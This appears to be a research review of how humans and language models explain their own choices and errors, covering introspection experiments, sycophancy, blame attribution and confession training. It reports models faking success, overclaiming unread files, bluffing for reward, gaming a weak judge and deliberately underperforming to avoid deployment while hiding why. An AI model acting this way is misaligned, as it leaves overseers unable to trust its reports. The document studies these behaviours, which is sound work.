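| The reply on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

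Only 42 justifications therefore clearly resemble the one about Lucifer. In 69 others, people described the reply they had actually chosen while looking at the wrong one. One person praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original reply contained. These people had some access to their real choice, even though they didn't object to the swap. They may have assumed the website had made a mistake, or they may not have looked closely at the page.

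In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had reported no swaps at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a study of pupil size suggesting that people sometimes register a swap without reporting it. So when people don't object, that is only weak evidence that they didn't notice, and doctors face the same problem when they interpret patients' silence.

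Many participants may not have had a strong preference to begin with. They agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Arguing for the wrong reply is easier if both seemed about equally good.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then gave 200 similar pairs to fifteen language models from eight companies. Each model chose a reply and explained why. The next message misstated the choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B, and asked what made A stronger. A control condition used the same words with the correct letter. Two language models separately judged whether each answer accepted the false statement.

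Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In an earlier trial run, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only one of 100 false statements. In that case, it had chosen B because it steered the discussion towards practical steps, and had called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the false statement, it wrote that A directly addressed the user's request, and it criticised the same feature of B it had praised, calling it "an unnecessary and confusing tangent".

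The models seem far better than people at noticing a swap, but their task was much easier. The people saw an altered page and had no record of their choice. With a printout of their earlier answers, they would probably have done well too. The models still had their original choice in the context, along with the reasons for it. A model only had to compare "Choice: B" with "you preferred Response A", which any other model reading the conversation could have done. So a model can detect the swap without any information about how it made the choice.

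To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu had them state only a letter in the first turn. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate then rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six caught nearly every false statement with or without the reasons.

Wu concludes that some models compare the new message with their earlier text, while others go back to the original replies. But the letter was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 could have noticed the mismatch every time. It may have taken the message as a request to argue for A, or gone along with the user, as models did much more often when Wu openly pressed them to reconsider. So "blindness" may be the wrong word for many of these cases. A better test of whether models monitor their own choices would also change the record.

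### An answer with a false owner

How a model treats an earlier answer depends partly on whose answer it appears to be. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then let it answer again, often after advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

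The difference was no longer significant when the researchers said that the first answer came from another model. The rates were then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Gemma therefore favoured an answer only when it was shown as Gemma's own. It also wasn't just copying what it saw, because when the researchers replaced its correct answers with wrong ones in an easy task about even numbers, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers.

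The model had to rely on the text to tell whose answer it was, much as Wu's participants relied on a heading. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect such a false record. They collected harmless preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters, and kept only those that a model expressed consistently across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite preference into the model's side of the conversation and asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from someone else.

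Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their form, and never identified its own text as inserted. The lowest rate was for a completely fabricated earlier reply, the closest equivalent to a swapped choice. That rate happens to match the 9.0% of swaps that people noticed, but the two figures measure different things because Wang and colleagues asked the model directly, whereas Wu's participants had to raise the matter themselves. When models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never pointed out that someone had replaced one of their replies.

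In another 28% of the cases with a fabricated reply, Claude went back to its usual preference without identifying the reply as not its own. This resembles the 69 justifications in which people described their real choice without mentioning the swap. But a model with a stable preference for independent games can arrive at it again, so its return doesn't show that it remembered anything.

Even correct detections may not involve self-monitoring. Claude models were much better at spotting inserted reasoning after a different model had rephrased it, so they were probably responding to style. In another test, Claude cited hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had accidentally left in the text. More explicit questions could also raise detection greatly, to 95% for inserted reasoning. These experiments change only the text, so they can't show whether a model is recognising its own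 style or using information about its earlier computation.

### Planting a concept

Anthropic's study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, changed the computation and left the text alone. Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about" a word such as "bread" and recorded its internal activity just before it replied. Subtracting the average activity for other words left a pattern that roughly represented bread. Lindsey could then add this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation:

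new activity = normal activity + strength × (activity for "bread" − average activity for other words)

A network processes text in a series of stages called layers, and Lindsey added the pattern at one layer at a time. He told the model that researchers might plant a "thought" in the network, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it wrote the planted word, and then named the concept correctly. This order rules out the possibility that the model merely noticed an odd word in its own text.

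Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded at noticing a planted concept about 20% of the time at the best strength and in the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it and Anthropic's other released models never claimed to notice one. In one example, planting a pattern from text in capital letters led Claude to report something related to loudness or shouting.

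Claude also failed some trials. With "ocean" planted, it wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, it denied noticing anything but wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of its denial. It then changed its answer based on rereading its own output.

Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could check only whether Claude had detected the planted concept and named it correctly. One reply compared the concept to a light coming on in a dark room full of tools, and nothing in the experiment supports that description. The warning in the prompt, which a user asking about an ordinary mistake wouldn't give, also helped a great deal. When Lindsey instead asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 answers suggested that Claude had noticed the planted concept.

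### A word that the model didn't choose

Lindsey's other main experiment is closer to the study of excuses, because the model had to account for something it had apparently said. Claude read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. The researchers filled in its reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had said that on purpose or by accident. Claude typically said it was an accident, which was right in the sense that it hadn't chosen the word.

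The researchers then repeated the conversation with the concept of bread planted in Claude's activity while it processed the earlier sentence. Claude was more likely to say it had meant to say "bread", and it gave a reason why bread had come to mind. In the published example, the reason was so strange that Claude backed away from it. In another example, with a different word, Claude gave a plausible reason and stood by it.

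The researchers tried this with 50 combinations of sentences and words. Planting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, so Claude wasn't just agreeing because something had disturbed its activity. Planting the right concept after the forced word didn't either. Claude's answer depended on whether the word matched what the network had represented beforehand, although the text of the conversation was the same throughout.

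That is a form of access that a reader of the conversation wouldn't have. Lindsey suggests that Claude compares the word in its reply with the word it had predicted, much as the brain may compare a movement with the one it predicted.

The reason Claude gave was still a confabulation. The researchers had put "bread" in the reply, so it would have been there whatever Claude's earlier activity had been. Claude could detect that the word matched this activity, but not where either had come from. It then made up the missing history, as the split-brain patient did when he linked the shovel to a chicken shed.

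The planted concept may also have worked by making the sentence seem to be about bread. The word would then look like a sensible reply, and Claude could infer that it had probably intended to say it. The researchers checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence, so the planting hadn't overwritten it. But a model might copy a sentence perfectly and still represent its subject wrongly. Both explanations involve internal values and not only text, but this one involves no memory of an intention.

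### Disowning a word and disowning an arm

Claude was right to disown the word when it said "it was an accident", although this sounds like a patient's false claim that their arm belongs to someone else. Claude made its mistake when it accepted the word as its own. That mistake is closer to the one in the rubber hand experiment, where patients with anosognosia claimed that a motionless hand had moved if they had meant to move it. In both experiments, an intention, or something that worked like one, led to a false claim of having acted.

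Bisiach's patient is a better comparison. She said that her left arm was her mother's until he poured cold water into her ear. The water changed neither the arm nor what she could see of it. Similarly, the researchers changed the network's activity without changing the conversation with Claude. In both cases, an answer about ownership depended on an internal state that the speaker didn't mention. However, the cold water made the patient's answer correct, while the planted concept made Claude's wrong.

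Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to behaving like a patient who disowns an arm when Wang and colleagues showed it records of coding work. It denied having written almost all of them, including most of its own successful work. But it gave nearly the same answer to everything, so it isn't clear that its own work seemed foreign to it in any sense. Mirna's error was far more selective, since she misidentified only her own left hand.

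The likeness is therefore mostly in how the answers depend on internal states, not in the condition itself. A patient can look at the arm and touch it for weeks, while a forced word is a single event in a conversation. Patients also often say the arm belongs to someone else, such as a husband or a doctor, but Claude only had to choose whether the word was intended or an accident. Claude's network was undamaged when it accepted "bread", so the experiment can't show what a brain lesion does.

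### Apples, hands and a cow

Other researchers have since repeated the test with planted concepts. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found further evidence that models' reports depend on their internal activity, but found the ability narrow and sensitive to prompt wording. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a much larger replication with 821 concepts and two large downloadable models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

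Both models detected planted concepts, and neither reported one when none was planted. At its best layer, Qwen reported detecting something in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the concept correctly at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, and had no clear connection to the planted concept.

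Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Two further results support this. When the researchers stopped adding the pattern before the model began its reply, the model still detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the pattern had been added at a later layer. Correct names also appeared later in the replies than wrong ones. This suggests the model first reports an anomaly and often guesses "apple", unless the planted pattern eventually pushes it towards the right word. If Claude works the same way, its naming the concept correctly is less impressive than it looks.

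Lindsey had checked that planted concepts didn't make Claude say yes to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original one and also found a more basic problem. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had a planted thought as to say that they had one themselves. Even at one of the more reliable layers, Qwen said 29% of the time that it had the feeling of having hands. In 16.3% of its coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

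At the layers the researchers considered reliable, Qwen reported its planted thoughts more often than any of these absurdities, so a tendency to say yes can't explain the whole effect. It could explain part of it, perhaps in Claude too. This objection applies less to the forced-word experiment, because Claude's answer there depended on whether the planted concept matched the word. The replications tested only whether models detect planted concepts, so they neither confirm nor undermine the forced-word result.

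Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people can correctly sense that something is going on and still invent an explanation. If this also applies to models' ordinary errors, a model could correctly report that something had gone wrong and then name a forgotten carry or an outdated version for the same reason that Qwen named an apple. Nobody planted a mistake in these experiments, so this remains a guess.

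Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, denied that anything had been planted even though its internal activity showed signs of detection. Giving it accurate information about how introspection might work in a language model raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.2%. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. When these models answered "no", their middle layers often favoured "yes" far more strongly than they did without a planted concept, but the last layers suppressed that answer.

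## Pressure, training and the wording of excuses and confessions

A speaker who doesn't know why something went wrong can blame a tool, apologise or admit ignorance. Not knowing the cause explains why a speaker may state a false one, but not why one speaker defends a failed action and another takes the blame for it. Patients often keep their explanations when a doctor challenges them. In some experiments, language models give theirs up much more easily, probably in part because of how companies train them.

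### Giving way to the user

Wu's experiment on swapped choices also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence or its own earlier answer. After a model chose which of two chatbot replies was better, the next message stated that choice correctly but said that the user thought the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure excludes two of the fifteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for them.

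Most of these models had caught nearly every false statement about what they had chosen, so losing track of their choice doesn't explain why they gave way. But which reply is better is partly a matter of taste, and the user's opinion is some evidence of what would help them, so a model that drops a preference this readily might still stand by a fact.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, had 14 models answer 210 questions covering facts, explanations and advice, then challenged the answers with objections such as "That's completely false" or "Your reasoning is flawed". In 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18.4% of the time, dropped it 15.1% of the time and replaced it with a different claim 1.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of cases and a small DeepSeek model in 40%.

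The models therefore kept their answers far more often than Wu's did. One likely reason is that Wu's message included the answer the user wanted, while these objections mostly said only that something was wrong.

A third of the replies explicitly apologised, but 58.7% of those kept the original claim, so a model can apologise without conceding anything. Another language model classified the replies. It agreed with a human expert 97.2% of the time about whether a reply apologised, but 70.9% of the time about what the reply did with the original claim. Two human experts agreed with each other on the claim about as often, at 69%.

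*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a similar mixture when users asserted something false. The models often included so much affirmation that a user could miss the correction. They also objected less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

### Apologies for nothing

Alnasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short invented conversation. A user asks for the capital of the UK, the model answers London, and the user says this is completely false. The model apologises "for the oversight" and says the capital is Edinburgh.

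The first answer was right, so there was no oversight. The apology gives a cause for an error that never happened, so only the complaint could have shaped it.

If the error is real, an apology is easier to believe than an excuse, because people rarely expect a false confession. But "I was careless" is as ungrounded as "the tool failed" if the model would have said it whatever had gone wrong. The excuse may even be the better explanation, because a user can check the tool but has nothing to check after an admission of carelessness.

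### Whether models shift blame as people do

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models for it. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures that could be the fault of either the agent or another party, such as a program that could have failed because of a bug or vague requirements. The other party was a human user in half of the records and another agent in the rest.

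Each model judged each record twice, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. It had to choose between a cause inside the agent and one outside it. The table shows how many of the 100 judgements in each setting changed with the role:

| Model | Human user: milder on itself | Human user: harsher on itself | Other agent: milder on itself | Other agent: harsher on itself |
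| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

In all twelve comparisons, more judgements shifted in the human direction than against it. Some changes would happen by chance, so the difference between the two columns is a fairer measure of the bias than the first column alone. That difference ranges from 4 to 26 percentage points.

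However, most judgements didn't change with the role. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of the 100 cases with a human user, but in only 42 of the 100 cases with another agent. Li and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but training models to be polite to customers might produce it. The pattern fits Lee's finding that when a user revealed a model's mistakes, the model almost never blamed anything external.

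None of these attributions is known to be false, because Li and colleagues wrote the failures to have no definite cause. The models hadn't done the work in the records, and a system prompt only gave them the role of the agent that had, so the shift in blame can't come from protecting a real record of their own. Training on human text could be enough to cause the shift, because people who write about their own failures often mention the circumstances.

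Li and colleagues also built a test in which the causes of failure were known. A model had to answer questions from documents or database tables retrieved in an earlier step. The cause was external if the necessary evidence was missing and internal if the evidence was there but the answer was wrong. QwQ-32B identified the right category 54.9% of the time for financial questions and 34.8% for database questions. A much smaller model reached 71.2% and 61.4% after training that rewarded correct attributions. The retrieved evidence was in the context, so the training taught the model to read a record more carefully, but not necessarily to monitor itself.

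Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, measured how much credit and blame LLM agents took for outcomes they had helped produce. Two agents each chose one of nine numbered places to look for food. Higher-numbered places had bigger rewards but more danger from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices, and each agent then rated its own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

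The agents assigned themselves 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.081 among 764 people who did the same task. The scale had five levels, 0.25 apart, so the agents' bias was about an eighth of one step. People's blame ratings were also more closely linked than their credit ratings to how risky their own choice had been, while the agents showed the reverse pattern. All 800 agents were copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with different instructions about risk, so other models might behave differently.

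### A fault one step away

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) provides the most useful result on self-excusing, an effect that disappeared. The study simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. An agent handled each step and could report a fault and say where it had started. The software inserted one fault at one of the first five steps, such as a missing document or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. In some runs three companies shared the six steps, and in others each step belonged to a different company.

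Arslan suspected that agents would be worse at tracing a fault to their own company than to another one. The raw figures seemed to confirm this:

| Agents | Companies | Correct when the fault began in the agent's company | Correct when it began elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

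But an agent's own company is also close to the agent in the chain. With six companies, any fault in the agent's own company is at the agent's own step. The agent finds the fault in the material it has just received, so it naturally concludes that the fault came from further up the chain.

GPT-4.1 Mini also had a tendency that could produce such a gap without any bias towards itself. When a document was missing, it blamed the first step in 95% of cases. An agent that always blamed the first step would show a gap if every agent from the faulty step onwards reported a fault. With six companies, five combinations of faulty step and reporting agent place the fault at the agent's own step, and the agent would be right in one of them (20%). Another 15 place it at an earlier step, and the agent would be right in five (33%). It would therefore seem to be excusing itself, even though it would blame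 itself whenever it handled the first step.

Arslan's decisive comparison shows that position in the chain explains nearly all of the apparent self-excusing. It used runs in which one company owned all six steps, so no agent could gain by blaming another company. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where in the chain the fault was. Splitting the chain among three companies barely changed accuracy at the same positions, which went from 97.7% to 97.6%, from 5.4% to 1.6%, and from 16.4% to 17.3%.

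This result doesn't rule out self-excusing elsewhere. The software had inserted the faults, so no agent had a mistake of its own to excuse, and nobody confronted the agents afterwards. But the result is a good reason to distrust raw counts of how often agents blame others. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both roles the same record.

Arslan also found that a wrong explanation can mislead whoever reads it next. When the GPT agents' reports all named the wrong origin, an auditing model that read them found the right one 4.1% of the time. Deleting only the clause that named the suspected origin raised this to 45.2%. When the right origin was among the agents' suggestions, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

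### Whose error it seems to be

Whether a model mentions an error can depend on who appears to have written it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a false statement into a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same statement as a user message, a tool output or an entry in a memory file. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective of these labels made the model point out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when they were in the memory file.

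In a control test, repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which suggests that the attention repetition draws to the statement doesn't fully explain the improvement. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found the same tendency in 14 models without reasoning traces. The models corrected errors attributed to the user but often missed identical ones attributed to themselves.

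The models often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the wrong step, which counts against reading this as defensiveness. The label made little difference to their final answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that training gives models a lot of practice in responding to other people's statements and very little in rejecting their own. In line with this, *Self-Correction Bench* reports that adding examples of self-correction to the training data reduces the problem.

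The effect is probably smaller in everyday use. Chen and colleagues tested 30 problems per combination and kept only those where the model had already failed to flag the error when not prompted to check. Many of the models were also fairly old, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every error under every label.

Some of Marcel's patients likewise recognised a problem with walking only when asked about the examiner. The resemblance is limited, because the patients were judging an ability and the models were commenting on a sentence. In both cases, though, failing to acknowledge one's own problem doesn't show that the relevant information is missing.

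### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning can favour a false report even if nobody wants one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a model that has to say whether a program is correct. Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. The model therefore gets a reward of b whenever it says "correct", with no check on whether it is right. If it says "buggy", it gets a reward of r only if it supplies an input on which the program fails.

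Suppose the program has a bug, and the model finds a working input with probability p. Saying "buggy" then earns p × r on average, and falsely saying "correct" always earns b. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. It therefore favours the honest answer roughly when

p × r / b > 1

One of the models had a success rate of 0.735 before this training. If both answers had a reward of 1, an honest attempt would get 0.735 on average and the bluff would get 1. The reward for a working input would have to be above 1.36 for an honest attempt to get more on average than the bluff. In experiments with several small models, honesty never collapsed when the ratio was above 1, but it usually did when the ratio was well below 1.

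The same reasoning applies to a coding agent's final report if the grader can't tell whether the work is finished, because the agent then earns the reward for writing "Done" and nothing for writing "I couldn't do it". But rewarding models too much for finding faults also does harm. When the ratio was 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

On one task, a simple program could still recover the truth from the model's internal values after the model had stopped reporting it. The model therefore had the relevant information but gave a false answer that earned more reward. This is closer to bluffing than to confabulation, although a habit reinforced by training needn't involve an intention to mislead.

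Other false reports may be honest mistakes that training encourages. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) points out that coding agents get clear feedback when a program crashes but little when it runs and does the wrong thing, so they may learn to treat a program that runs as a finished task. This explanation fits less well with *Failure as a Process* (2026), which found that agents faked success in 26% of failed runs, starting at the point where they could no longer recover. An agent that had overlooked the failure would have no reason to start then.

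*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers a way to separate such explanations. Researchers train a model to believe that its grader rewards one thing while someone else, such as the user, wants another, then observe which it does. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward. In their own tests, agents that hadn't opened all the files they were supposed to review claimed they had, or didn't mention the omission, 80.4% of the time.

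Training doesn't always push models towards false reports. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that often admitted its failures on arithmetic puzzles and trained it in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. Ten admitted failure more often than the original model and ten less often.

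Tiny differences in training were enough to change how often models admitted failure. In the most extreme of eight tests, Feng and colleagues continued training from the same saved state ten times, changing only the random sampling. The resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. Their use of a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when nothing in training determined when to use it. Whether a model apologises or claims success may therefore be partly an accident of training, at least in small models. Developers can reward admissions directly, but Feng and colleagues found that this works only if the model still produces some, because training can't reinforce an answer that never occurs.

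### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for rewarding a model's admissions without changing the reward for its main answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report called a confession. In this report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.

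OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure doesn't show how often the model confessed when it did break its instructions. It would be the same for a model that broke them in 44% of cases and failed to confess to 10% of those violations as for one that broke them in 5% of cases and failed to confess to 88%.

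In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it admitted that it had missed the word counts. OpenAI had deliberately used a weak judge that such labels could fool. During training, the model got better at fooling the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end, it confessed to nearly all of its violations.

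Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because the truth is usually easier to support than a lie. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, and the judge can verify an honest admission more often than that, honesty earns more reward. For example, pointing to a sentence with the wrong number of words is much easier than writing a whole letter with the right number.

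A method that rewards confessing could also produce false confessions. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, it mostly said so or didn't mention the bad behaviour, and training changed this very little. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed a specific objective. This is good evidence that the model doesn't confess to everything. But the comparison was about whether a violation had taken place, so a confession that admitted a real violation but invented its cause could still count as a success.

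The failures fit this distinction, since OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example because the model hadn't recognised its mistake. A model can disclose a shortcut that is in its context, such as the false word counts, but not a cause it can't detect. The judge also isn't given the right answer, and it rewards explanations backed by evidence. It can check a word count, but if a model blamed an arithmetic error on a forgotten carry, the judge would have no record of the computation to check.

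Confessions can leave out even a cause that the model could have read. In one test, Barak and colleagues told the model that nobody would deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Training seemed to make confessions worse on this test. When they read the confessions, they found that the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. In other tests, which measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitoring program often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace.

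*Split Personality Training* (2026) develops the idea by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't make the main model worse at its job. This removes one risk of training confessions, but the reporter would still need some way to find the cause of an error.

Barak and colleagues noted that a confessing model may have such a route, because it can use the intermediate values left over from its original answer. They proposed comparing its confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's, but had not yet made this comparison.
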